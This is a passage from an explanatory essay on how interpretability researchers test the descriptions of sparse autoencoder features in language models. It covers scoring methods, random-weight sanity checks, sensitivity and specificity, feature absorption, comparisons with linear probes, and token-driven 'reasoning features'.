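4. "I could come with you, or maybe, no, you go ahead."
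5. Share prices rose until noon and then dithered, as if maybe they had gone far enough.
6. Maybe we should wait another week before we tell him.

The descriptions "the word maybe", "uncertain language" and "literal or figurative hesitation" each fit all six, with the share prices as the figurative case in the third. A model that has to give one short phrase could choose any of them, but the third makes the feature sound much more impressive than the first.

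Ordinary scoring would hardly help to choose among the three descriptions. The scoring model would have to distinguish more passages like these from random ones about football transfers or sourdough, so all three would score close to 1. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge the problem. Random inactive passages seldom contain the word a feature fires on, so they can't show whether it fires on that word everywhere or only in certain contexts. EleutherAI, the research group behind the software, gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" is wrong for this feature, but random text would rarely expose the error.

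Separating the three descriptions takes texts on which they disagree:

| Added text | The word "maybe" | Uncertain language | Literal or figurative hesitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The song "Call Me Maybe" came out in 2011. | fires | silent | silent |
| The jar is probably Roman, though it could be a later copy. | silent | fires | silent |
| He walked to the end of the diving board, looked down and walked back. | silent | silent | fires |
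| The recovery stalled in March, picked up in April and stalled again. | silent | silent | fires |

The last two rows also separate literal from figurative hesitation. If the feature fires on the diver but not on the recovery, half of the third description is wrong. If it fires on none of the four texts, that would suggest it responds only to a combination, such as the word "maybe" in a sentence about a decision. Any single sentence has other properties that could activate the feature (the jar sentence is about archaeology as well as doubt), so a real test would need dozens of texts per row.

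### Why the strongest firings give tidy descriptions

The six texts are artificial, but choosing samples by strength tends to produce similar sets. Suppose the word "maybe" adds 2 to the strength of a feature, an uncertain tone adds 2 and a halted action adds 2. Passages with all three produce the strongest firings, at 6, and a model given only those passages cannot determine which of the three matters. The song title and the diver also make the feature fire, but only at strength 2, so they are far down the list.

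Paulo and colleagues compared descriptions based on a feature's strongest firings with descriptions based on firings of all strengths. Those based on the strongest firings were more concise and better at ruling out inactive passages, but they missed more of the weaker firings. For one feature, the strongest firings led to the description "the concept of a buffer", something that separates or protects one thing from another. The description based on firings of all strengths added "buff", "buffs" and the television series *Buffy*. The first description scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, and the second scored 0.95 and 0.93. The feature seems to depend on the spelling "buff" at least as much as on the concept of a buffer.

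Sampling firings of all strengths can also produce a worse description. Another feature's strongest firings led to a clear description about food and leftovers, which scored 0.89 on both tests. Firings of all strengths led to a vague phrase about prepositions, articles and possession, which scored 0.57 and 0.54. The weak firings may have been mostly noise, or the model may have missed a pattern in them. Anyone checking a published description should therefore look at both kinds of sample and find out which kind the score came from. If researchers take both the description and the test passages from the strongest firings, they can't tell from the score whether the description fails for weaker ones.

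### Revising and falsifying descriptions

Since the method was introduced, researchers have doubted descriptions that nobody has tried to refute. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, treated each of GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 neurons as a claim that the neuron fires on all texts about a concept and on no others. Even GPT-4's most confident descriptions had high error rates.

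*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) later made attempts at refutation part of the procedure. GPT-5 reads a feature's ten strongest passages and proposes four rival descriptions. For each one, it writes a new text, runs it through the model and measures how strongly the feature fires. It then accepts, rejects or narrows the description, or tries another text. The paper compared the final descriptions with ones made by Neuronpedia's method. GPT-5 wrote new texts to fit each description, and the score measured how reliably the feature fired on them. In layer 23 of gpt-oss-20b, Neuronpedia's method scored 0.12 and SAGE scored 0.67. Across three models and four layers, Neuronpedia's method scored between 0.09 and 0.75, and SAGE between 0.23 and 0.97. These figures are based on only ten features per layer.

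Revising the descriptions helped much less when GPT-5 only had to predict firings on existing text. The ordinary descriptions scored 0.52 to 0.70 on this task, and the revised ones scored 0.65 to 0.83. So a description can work fairly well for this task and still be a poor guide to what makes the feature fire.

Three of the four corrections that Han and colleagues present made the feature's description less abstract. A feature described as detecting negative contractions fired on "can't" but not on "won't" or "don't". One described as detecting land-based habitats and animals mainly detected the word "terrestrial", and one for Java exceptions tracked the string "IllegalArgument". The fourth correction made the description more abstract, as the feature fired on code for locks in multithreaded programs in Python, C++ and Java but stayed at its baseline on "He turned the lock on the door". These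 are showcase examples, so they can't be used to estimate how often a feature with a conceptual description really detects a single word, but they do show that a few well-chosen sentences can be enough to find out.

The method is less reliable for concepts like hesitation. GPT-5 writes each test text so that the feature should fire if the description is right. A text written to express hesitation will probably contain "maybe" or "I don't know", so it would also activate a feature for those words, and the wrong description would pass. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, look for sentences that closely resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature. They report that such sentences refute overly broad descriptions more effectively and expose biases in existing methods. They also break a description into components,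 which suits a feature with more than one trigger. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) combine counterexamples with token injection, which adds suspected cue words to other text.

Other methods skip parts of the procedure. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) generates the description from the feature's direction, without using passages where the feature fires, so the choice of passages can't bias it. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) proposes two ways to score features without a written description. These would help to compare autoencoders, but someone who wants to know whether a feature stands for hesitation still needs the description.

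### High scores without a description

A high score may not even require a description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 features of GPT-2 Small. In active passages, the software marks only the tokens with fairly strong activity, but in inactive passages it marks a fixed number of tokens, based on how many are active at all in the active passages. As a result, the inactive passages had 3.6 marks on average and the active ones had 1.9. A simple rule that is given the fixed number and counts the marks reached an accuracy of 0.969, while the language models that had read the descriptions reached 0.838. A version of the rule that infers the number from the marks reached 0.902 on 500 further features, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

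Chen found no sign that the language models' predictions followed the number of marks, and removing the cue did not change the score of the one model he retested. He also scored descriptions on passages cut at random places, so that the position of the strongest token gave no clue. On these passages, one scoring model's predictions correlated with the real strengths at 0.331 when it had the right description and at 0.013 when it had another feature's, so descriptions do carry information. But a score of 0.9 is impressive only if a rule that ignores the description scores much lower on the same passages, and published scores seldom include that comparison.

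### Autoencoders with random parts

Even a description that predicts firing well could belong to a feature that training did little to shape. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how much of a good score depends on what the autoencoder learns. They trained ordinary autoencoders with 73,728 features on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, and compared them with three handicapped versions:

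- **Frozen decoder.** The feature directions $\mathbf{d}_i$ keep their random starting values, and training adjusts everything else.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The directions may move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.
- **Frozen encoder.** The weights $\mathbf{e}_i$, which determine what each feature responds to, stay random. Training sets only the thresholds and the decoder.

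GPT-4o-mini wrote a description of each of 200 random features, based on up to 15 of the passages where the feature was most active. It then used the description to sort 50 passages where the feature was active from 50 random passages where it was inactive. Fully trained autoencoders averaged 0.90 and the soft-frozen version 0.87 (0.88 in the body of the paper). The researchers also ran two tests that need no description. In probing, a simple classifier uses the single most useful feature to recognise, for example, the sentiment of a review or the topic of a news story. In causal editing, the researchers swap feature strengths between, say, "Paris" and "Tokyo", and check that the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

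The abstract reports 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. These figures come from different handicapped versions, as the results for one common design, BatchTopK, show:

| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance captured | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
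| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

No single version with random parts matches the trained autoencoder on every test. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, the trained autoencoders were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. Still, most of the probing gaps are small for features that are supposed to depend on learning. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* audited SAEBench, the test suite that supplied the probing and editing tests, and found two of its other measures unfit for use and the rest noisier than researchers had assumed. A gap of 0.03 is therefore weak evidence, whichever version it favors.

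The description score of 0.87 is weaker evidence against trained features than it looks. The encoder determines when a feature fires, and the soft-frozen version's encoder is fully trained. Its directions also aren't very random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of 0.6 in any direction at right angles to that point. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that such a direction has practically no chance of reaching a similarity of 0.8 with a given concept's direction, but training can bring any of them to about 0.6. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

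The frozen encoder is the fairer comparison for descriptions because chance determines what each of its features responds to. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7, far fewer than in the trained autoencoder, though perhaps more than one would expect from random weights. The share is probably this high because Gemma itself is fully trained. Its activation vectors for related words are already close together, so even a random direction can pick out a group of them.

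How relevant the result is to subtle concepts depends on what kind of features the random versions produced. Korznikov and colleagues looked at the best-scoring features and described many of them as abstract and high-level. They give two examples from the soft-frozen decoder and one from the frozen encoder: "time-related expressions indicating future events and deadlines", "terms related to measurements and quantities", and "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals". Each is broader than a single word but still a group of words with related meanings, so a search using a good thesaurus could find most instances. None of these features would have to respond to a story that shows a kind act without using words for kindness, and the paper reports no counterexamples that would test for this.

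Partly random autoencoders can yield word-group features with good scores, but no published work shows that they yield features for attitude or figurative sense. This is a reason to doubt public features with descriptions such as "hedging or uncertain language", because "perhaps", "might" and "it seems" form the same kind of group as the kindness words. It would be a much weaker reason to doubt a feature that fires on the diver who walks back, if one were demonstrated.

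### Recovering known features

Nobody has a list of a real model's true features to check an autoencoder's features against. Korznikov and colleagues therefore made artificial activation vectors from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. They gave each autoencoder exactly 3,200 features and the correct target for how many should be active, then looked for a close match to each known direction.

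When all directions appeared equally often, TopK, a design that allows a fixed number of active features per vector, recovered 99.9% of them. The other three recovered almost none. One of these, BatchTopK, found 3 of 3,200, although it captured about two thirds of the variance. In the more realistic case, the directions' frequencies ranged from about 1 in 16 vectors to 1 in 300,000. All four designs captured about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

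If real autoencoders behave like the artificial ones, they are more likely to miss the concept of musical genres that express discontent than the word "maybe", because passages about such genres are surely less common. An autoencoder can also rebuild activation vectors well with features that match none of the true directions.

The artificial data are a hard test because the active directions are crowded, with 20 in 100 dimensions, compared with about 160 active features in 2,304 dimensions in the Gemma experiments. But the directions also occur independently, which makes the test easier, since real concepts tend to occur together. On a separate benchmark with correlated features, TopK again came closest to the true directions. Its advantage did not carry over to Gemma, where its partly random versions were about as competitive as those of the other designs. Korznikov and colleagues present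 their results as a criticism of the tests, and explicitly not as a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

### Language models with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomized the language model instead. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replaced the learned weights with random ones, and trained ordinary autoencoders on the models' activations. A model with random weights has learned nothing about language, so its features can't reflect learned concepts such as hesitation or music.

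In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions were nearly the same. In a control where every occurrence of a word got new random numbers, the scores fell almost to chance. This suggests that the random version scored well because a random network still turns the same word into similar numbers each time. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature for "stop", and "the word stop" is a correct description of it with an excellent score. In the smaller models, trained weights scored higher than random ones, as Bricken and colleagues had found for their one-layer network.

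Heap and colleagues then measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. If $p_t$ is the share of a feature's total strength that falls on token $t$, the spread is the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

which is 0 for a feature that fires on a single word and 3 for one that fires equally on eight. In the trained models, the spread increased from layer to layer. In the random models, it stayed low, and features tended to fire on one word or a few. So training does appear to produce less word-bound features, and the usual scores fail to register the difference. The paper's first title was *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*. The later one puts the blame on the scores.

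However, a wide spread doesn't prove that a feature represents an abstract concept. The control with fresh random numbers had a consistently high spread because its features fired on words with nothing in common. A feature that fired on words for kindness would have both a wide spread and a good score, but it would still be tracking vocabulary.

Human labels may work better. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) matched features in image models to attributes that people had labelled, such as a bird's striped belly. They then changed one attribute of an image at a time and checked whether the matching features switched on or off. Of the measures they compared, only these two reliably distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones. A similar test for hesitation would use pairs of passages that differ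 only in whether somebody hesitates, with the same words of doubt in both or in neither.

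## Measuring how often the feature fires rightly and how often it misses

A description can fit every passage on which a feature fires and still mislead people, because those passages leave out the cases where the feature should have fired but didn't. So researchers need to measure both sensitivity (the share of texts containing the concept on which the feature fires) and specificity (the share of the feature's firings on which the concept is present).

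### Counting hits and misses

Suppose somebody hesitates in 10,000 of a million passages. A feature described as "hesitation" fires on 1,000 of the million, and 900 of those show hesitation.

| | Hesitation | No hesitation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Feature is silent | 9,100 | 989,900 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

Of the feature's 1,000 firings, 900 are on hesitant passages, so its specificity is 90%. Its sensitivity is 9%, because it fires on only 900 of the 10,000 hesitant passages. Someone who browses only the firings will see that nine in ten are correct but won't see the 9,100 hesitant passages the feature missed.

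Machine-learning papers usually call these two figures precision and recall, and often combine them into one number, F1:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{specificity} \times \text{sensitivity}}{\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity}}$$

This feature's F1 is only 0.16. In medicine, "specificity" instead means the share of healthy people who test negative. By that definition the feature would reach 99.99%, but almost any feature that seldom fires would score about as high.

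A description score would barely reflect the misses. If the scoring model recognised hesitation perfectly, it would accept 90% of the active passages and reject 99% of the inactive ones, because few random passages contain hesitation. The description "hesitation" would therefore score about 0.95, even though the feature misses 91% of hesitation.

Both figures also depend on how strong a firing has to be before it counts. If only the 200 strongest firings count, and 198 of them show hesitation, specificity rises to 99% and sensitivity falls to 2%.

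Specificity takes much less work to measure than sensitivity. A hundred firings are enough for a rough estimate, and every public page for a feature shows some. Measuring sensitivity requires a hundred passages that show hesitation, chosen without checking whether the feature fires on them. If one passage in a hundred shows hesitation, finding that many means reading about 10,000.

### Grading the firings of four features

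When Claude 3 Opus graded the firings of four Claude 3 Sonnet features, it was measuring specificity. Templeton and colleagues gave it a scale from 0 to 3:

- **3:** the description cleanly identifies the text where the feature fires.
- **2:** it is loosely related to that text, or related to the words nearby.
- **1:** it is only vaguely related, or related to a more distant part of the passage.
- **0:** it is irrelevant to the whole passage.

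The four features were for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, popular tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. Strong firings matched the descriptions very well, and the grades dropped as the firings got weaker. The bridge feature fired faintly on other San Francisco landmarks. The transit feature fired faintly on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for which parts.

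Templeton and colleagues offer several explanations for this drift. Weak firings might reflect low confidence that the concept is present, or mark things that are only related to it. They might also come from interference between overlapping directions or from flaws in the autoencoder, or the feature's description might be slightly wrong. The researchers were not too concerned, because the strongest firings affect the model's output most. That reasoning is fair for output, but someone who wants to know what the feature stands for can't ignore the weak firings, which can outnumber the strong ones.

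When a public transport feature fires weakly on a through-hole, the drift from its concept is easy to spot. A hesitation feature might fire weakly on polite requests, slow speech or cautious scientific prose, where it is harder to judge relevance. For example, a rater could reasonably wonder whether "it would perhaps be wise to wait" deserves a 3 or a 1. Templeton and colleagues say their more abstract features are harder to assess quantitatively.

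"Scaling Monosemanticity" offers no rigorous way to measure sensitivity at scale. Producing texts about a concept without favouring some kinds over others is difficult, and a feature may stand for something narrower than its description and so miss many texts that fit it. As a basic check, the paper tests the Golden Gate Bridge feature on the first sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in several languages, with any English in brackets removed. In every language shown, it was the most active feature on average. This is an easy test, because an encyclopedia article's opening sentence is about as central an example as one could find.

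### Searching for texts where the feature should fire

In a July 2024 note from Anthropic, Nicholas Turner, Adam Jermyn and Joshua Batson tried to measure the sensitivity of the same four features. For each concept, Claude 3.5 Sonnet read 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens and rated each one's relevance to the concept from 0 to 10. The researchers then checked whether the feature fired anywhere in the relevant snippets. Different versions of Claude mostly agreed on the ratings, and so did people who spot-checked them.

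Too few snippets mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge to measure how often that feature missed. The other three features did not fire on most of the snippets where their concept was present, even when Claude had given the snippet a high rating. The brain sciences feature missed a passage, rated 10, about molecules that stop nerve fibres from growing through a scar. The tourist feature missed a description of Angkor Wat from the air, and the transit feature missed a discussion of ring roads and tunnel-boring machines.

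Turner, Jermyn and Batson also looked for the most sensitive feature in the dictionary for each concept. For tourist attractions, they found one that responds to the history of such places and fired on every snippet rated 9 or 10. For brain sciences, the most sensitive feature seemed to concern the methods of experiments on human subjects, and for transit they could not tell what it meant. Other features fill some of the gaps. One, for example, fires very close to the word "brain", often where the original feature does not. So a family of features may together cover a broad topic. But the researchers could not account for all the clear instances this way, and they asked readers to treat the note like early results at a lab meeting.

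Templeton and colleagues selected these concepts for their plain meanings, and I expect a hesitation feature to have gaps at least as large. Like the bridge, Amodei's other example, musical genres that express discontent, is probably a rare topic, so a search of this size might find too few passages to test the feature.

### Writing new texts that resemble the samples

Instead of searching for suitable texts, researchers can have a language model write them. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, took 15 samples per feature, ten of them from its strongest firings. Each sample was the active token with ten tokens on either side. GPT-4.1-mini then wrote ten new texts that kept what the samples had in common and varied in the same ways. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new texts on which it fires.

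The writer sees no description of the feature, because if the feature failed to fire on a text written from a description, either the feature or the description could be the cause. In early trials, adding a description made the new texts less likely to set off the feature, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 features from a dictionary of about a million for Gemma 2 2B, and 2,061 met their conditions. Most of these had high sensitivity. But of the 1,347 with description scores of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, meaning they failed to fire on at least half of the texts written to resemble their own samples. Of those 82, 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less, and eight fired on none of the texts. For three of the eight, the cause may be the test itself, because the new texts began abruptly with the words that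 were supposed to trigger the feature. Across all 2,061 features, the correlation between sensitivity and description score was only 0.24.

A low figure might just mean that GPT-4.1-mini wrote poor imitations. To check, raters who didn't know where each text came from compared 102 texts with features' real samples. Of the 62 new texts that had failed to set off their feature, they rated 79% "indistinguishable" from the samples, close to the 83% for real samples, and only one "unrelated". They judged all 16 texts written for other features to be weakly related or unrelated. The check was small, with only 24 real samples, and one of the researchers helped with the rating, but it makes bad imitation an unlikely explanation for most of the failures.

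Average sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries, falling from between 0.92 and 0.94 with about 65,000 features to between 0.85 and 0.87 with about a million. The decline persisted when Tian and colleagues adjusted for how often the features fire, and it also appeared in seven autoencoder designs with smaller dictionaries. Amodei's examples may come from Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionary of 34 million features, which is more than 30 times larger than any in this test. Nobody has measured whether the decline continues at that size.

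To enter the test, a feature had to supply at least 15 samples from 2 million tokens, and at least 90% of its shortened samples still had to activate it. These rules excluded 51% of features in the smaller dictionaries and 79% in the largest. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that this may favour simple features that don't depend on a long context. A feature that needs half a page of text to recognise hesitation would be excluded, because the shortened samples are about 21 tokens long. The Llama feature described as "hedging or uncertain language" fires about 100 times in 2 million tokens, so it would be frequent enough, but a feature for angry genres of music might not be.

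Sensitivities of around 0.9 are compatible with Anthropic's finding that features miss most relevant snippets, because the two studies used different kinds of text. Turner, Jermyn and Batson looked for everything that fits a concept as people describe it, while Tian and colleagues used only texts that closely resemble the samples. Suppose the 900 hesitant passages that activate the invented feature all contain "maybe". GPT-4.1-mini would put "maybe" in its new texts too, and the feature could fire on 95% of them but still fire on only 9% of hesitant passages. A low result in this test is therefore good evidence that a feature is unreliable, while a high result shows that it responds consistently to something, which may be much narrower than its description.

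*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) uses "sensitivity" in yet another sense, to mean whether a feature stays active when someone rephrases the text. It cautions that some features may properly depend on wording.

### Feature absorption

Researchers understand one cause of misses well. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) showed that a general feature can fail to fire exactly where a narrower feature fires, which they call feature absorption. It happens because training penalizes feature activity, as an invented example shows.

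Suppose a model uses the direction (1, 0) for hesitation and (0, 1) for whatever is peculiar to cold feet before a wedding. Cold feet always involve hesitation, so a passage about a groom who can't bring himself to leave the car gives the activation vector (1, 1). Other hesitant passages give (1, 0). There are two ways to rebuild these vectors perfectly with two features:

- **Both features fire on the groom.** The general feature adds (1, 0) and the narrow one adds (0, 1). Each has a strength of 1, so the charge is 2λ.
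- **Only the narrow feature fires on the groom.** It adds (1, 1), which covers the hesitation as well. The length of that direction is √2, so the charge is about 1.41λ. The general feature has encoder weights of (1, −1), which give 1 − 1 = 0 on the groom and 1 on other hesitant passages.

Training minimises the loss, which is lower when the general feature doesn't fire on the groom. That feature would still fire on a nervous diver, a wavering investor and a witness who can't decide whether to speak. The sampled passages where it fires would all look correct, so a description based on them wouldn't mention that it fails to fire on weddings.

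Chanin and colleagues first reproduced absorption in artificial data with four known directions. An autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only together with another.

They then looked for it in language models, using the first letters of words because the correct answer is never in doubt. One Gemma 2 2B feature seemed to fire on words that start with S, but it did not fire on "short". A feature for the word "short" fired instead, and its direction contained a small component of the direction for S. Setting the "short" feature to zero sharply reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter, but had no significant effect once the researchers had removed the S component from the feature's direction. So the model still had the information about the letter, but the autoencoder represented it in another feature.

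Absorption appeared in every language-model autoencoder that Chanin and colleagues tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active features per token. *SAEBench* (2025) illustrates absorption with a feature that fires on 95% of words that start with S and fails on an arbitrary 5%. The effect of dictionary size is consistent with the decline in sensitivity that Tian and colleagues measured, although they did not show that absorption causes it. Matryoshka autoencoders, a newer design meant to cope better with large dictionaries, also lost sensitivity as they grew.

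Absorption differs from feature splitting, in which narrower features replace a broad one but can still cover it together. Absorption also gives no obvious sign that anything is missing. To detect it, Chanin and colleagues needed a separate classifier that identifies words starting with S. A classifier for hesitation would need passages that people have labelled, and nobody seems to have measured absorption for any attitude.

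### Features against trained classifiers

With labelled passages, one can also build a detector without an autoencoder. The standard choice is a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activation vector and gives the probability that the concept is present:

$$p(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b)}}$$

The probe's expression, $\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b$, has the same form as the encoder of a single feature, but the two get their weights from different training. The probe is trained on examples that people have labelled "hesitation" or "no hesitation", while the feature is trained to help reconstruct activation vectors from a small number of active features. The probe should therefore be more accurate on a concept chosen in advance, and a smaller advantage indicates that the feature matches the concept more closely.

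Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, made this comparison on 113 labelled text data sets, mostly with Gemma 2 9B. The tasks ranged from recognising basketball players' names to tweets that express happiness. They made the test generous to the autoencoder by training a classifier on 16 or 128 of its features at once. They also tested with very few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels or test texts unlike the training texts, and on average the features gave no advantage in any of these harder conditions. In the ordinary comparison, the features beat the other methods on 2.2% of the data sets.

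The researchers scored detectors by AUC, the chance that a text with the concept gets a higher score than a text without it. Guessing gives 0.5. One feature, described as "mentions of living rooms", reached 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 after they were translated into French, because it did not fire on the French phrase. The description fits English text but is too broad, and testing on English alone would not have shown this. By contrast, the Golden Gate Bridge feature passed the same kind of test.

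A good AUC doesn't prove that a feature's description is right. One feature distinguished human writing from ChatGPT's with an AUC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. In that data set, the machine-written texts were more likely to end in a full stop.

One result, from Kantamneni and colleagues, favours features over probes. They examined a well-known collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. The majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels. On the sentences with apparently wrong labels, a single feature that fires on ungrammatical text did better than a probe trained on the faulty labels. The two were about equally accurate on the whole collection. Labels for hesitation would surely contain mistakes too, so a feature not trained on them could be a useful check.

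Features usually do worse than linear probes. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested both on detecting harmful intent in requests. A linear probe was almost perfect, even on kinds of text it had not seen in training. The best single feature did worse, and groups of five or more features came close but did not quite match the probe on the new kinds of text. The team gives two possible explanations, either of which could also apply to hesitation: the autoencoder may have failed to learn a concept that the model has, or the model may have no single concept of harmful intent, so that the probe combines many others.

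Artificial data can distinguish between these explanations because the true concepts are known. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), the best autoencoder design reached an F1 of about 0.88, while linear probes averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent concepts. Autoencoders can therefore perform worse than probes even when every concept is present in the data, although this doesn't rule out the other explanation for harmful intent.

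A concept can also be spread over several features. *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026) studied a model that predicts the shapes of proteins. The best single feature for helices, a common shape, had an F1 of 0.73, compared with 0.85 for an ordinary probe. But a probe trained on all the features together recovered about 97% of the ordinary probe's performance on such shapes. Language models could also spread concepts over several features, which would fit Anthropic's idea of families of features.

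Samuel Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected to the DeepMind team's interpretation of its result. He argued that even if an autoencoder decomposed a model perfectly, a classifier built on a few of its features might not generalise better than an ordinary probe. I think he is right that losing to a probe doesn't show that a feature is meaningless. But it does count against using the feature as a detector, and a wide gap is a reason to doubt that the feature's description is accurate.

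### Features as a way to discover concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, accept that features make poor detectors. They cite Kantamneni and colleagues, as well as *AxBench* (2025), where four other methods, including linear probes and asking a language model, beat sparse autoencoders at detecting 500 concepts. They point out that an activation vector rebuilt by an autoencoder contains less information than the original, so a detector based on it starts at a disadvantage. But all these comparisons begin with a concept somebody has already chosen, and Peng and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders are most useful when nobody knows which concept to look for.

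Their main example is a study of news headlines. The researchers trained an autoencoder on numerical summaries of the headlines and selected the features that best predicted how much attention a headline got. A language model described those features, and each description became a hypothesis, such as "headlines that mention this get more clicks". The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than competing methods, and human raters found them more helpful. One concept learned from the headlines was "protests or actions of dissent", which is close to discontent. Four of its seven sample headlines use the word "protest", but the others don't, including one about people in Mexico taking to the streets.

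Missed cases do less harm when researchers use the autoencoder to suggest concepts, because they can then label the headlines for each concept directly and stop using the feature. The labels would show if the feature had missed most headlines about protest, for example, or if its description was wrong.

Some researchers think this leaves out the more important uses. Peng and colleagues mention the view that the most important problems, such as steering, start from known concepts. In the discussion of the DeepMind results, Marks attributed only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability research to finding problems nobody had anticipated.

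The argument about discovery does suit Amodei's examples, since few people would have thought to search a model for "genres of music that express discontent". It supports the phrase as an idea worth testing but gives no reason to believe that the feature tracks what the phrase describes. Someone who counted the invented hesitation feature's firings to find out how often a model's answers express hesitation would miss 91% of the cases. They could instead label the answers for hesitation, then compare the labels with the firings to measure the feature's sensitivity. None of the public pages for hesitation or music features gives that figure.

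## Testing whether the feature follows the concept or particular words

A feature that fires only on "wait", "perhaps" and "hmm" can look like a hesitation feature on ordinary samples, and one that fires only on "punk", "grunge" and "protest" can look like a feature for discontented music. Ruling this out requires texts that contain the words without the concept, and texts that express the concept without the words. The code-error feature in Claude 3 Sonnet passed a small test of this kind when it did not fire on a typo in English prose.

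The cue words also have more than one use. Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, produce "wait" very often. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) describes "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Hmm" as frequent markers of a switch to another line of thought. *Oops, Wait* (2026) sorts each "wait" by whether it comes before or after the point where the model's probability for its answer jumps. The model typically uses the word before the jump to extend or reconsider its argument, and after the jump to double-check or summarise a result it already has. A feature for the word "wait" would fire on both uses, and a reader who saw only examples of the model reconsidering might well describe the feature as hesitation.

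The closest large test concerns reasoning. Several groups had reported "reasoning features", which they found by looking for features much more active on worked solutions than on ordinary text. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested whether such features follow the reasoning itself or the phrases people and models use to write it out.

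### Adding a few words to unrelated text

The main experiments cover 14 settings, pairing each of seven combinations of model and layer with two collections of reasoning text. The models are Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 4B and DeepSeek's reasoning version of Llama 8B. One collection contains hard mathematics problems with worked solutions, and the other contains general questions with written-out reasoning. In each setting, Ma and colleagues took the 100 features whose activity differed most between the reasoning text and a large sample of general web text.

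For each feature, the researchers listed the tokens that activated it most strongly in the reasoning text. They then inserted a few of these tokens into ordinary 64-token passages, for example three single tokens at the start or two pairs of neighbouring tokens further in. They tried eight ways of inserting the tokens and kept the one with the largest effect. They measured the effect with Cohen's d, which is the difference between the feature's average activation strengths with and without the added tokens, divided by the typical spread of the strengths. If the strengths follow a bell curve, a d of 0.8 means that the average altered passage activates the feature more strongly than 79% of the unaltered ones do, and a d of 0.2 means more strongly than 58%.

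| Effect size | Label | Share of all 1,400 results | Range across the 14 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more (p < 0.01) | token-driven | 44% | 23–66% |
| 0.5 to 0.8 (p < 0.01) | partially token-driven | 12% | 6–16% |
| 0.2 to 0.5 (p < 0.05) | weakly token-driven | 18% | 14–25% |
| below 0.2, or not significant | context-dependent | 26% | 10–55% |

In the often-quoted result, added tokens raised the activity of 45% to 90% of the features, including small effects, depending on the setting. Eight further settings bring the total to 22. In six of these eight, which used Llama 3.1 8B and two Gemma 2 models, the range was 43% to 83%. The other two ranked the features differently, and their figures were 95% and 96%. In the Gemma 2 models, though, only 1% to 8% of features showed large effects.

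Adding the tokens didn't always bring a feature up to its usual level on reasoning text. In one setting with Gemma 3 12B, the average strength rose from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on real reasoning. The median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on real reasoning, so a minority of strong responses accounts for much of the rise in the average. Ma and colleagues report no comparison with randomly chosen words, so some of the effect could come from disturbing the passage, especially since the most effective method in that setting was to put the tokens at the start.

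Another of their results supports the same conclusion without inserting anything. For the same Gemma 3 model and layer, the top 100 features for the mathematics collection and the top 100 for the general questions shared only 11 to 32 features. If the features followed reasoning as such, more of them should have appeared on both lists.

### Building counterexamples

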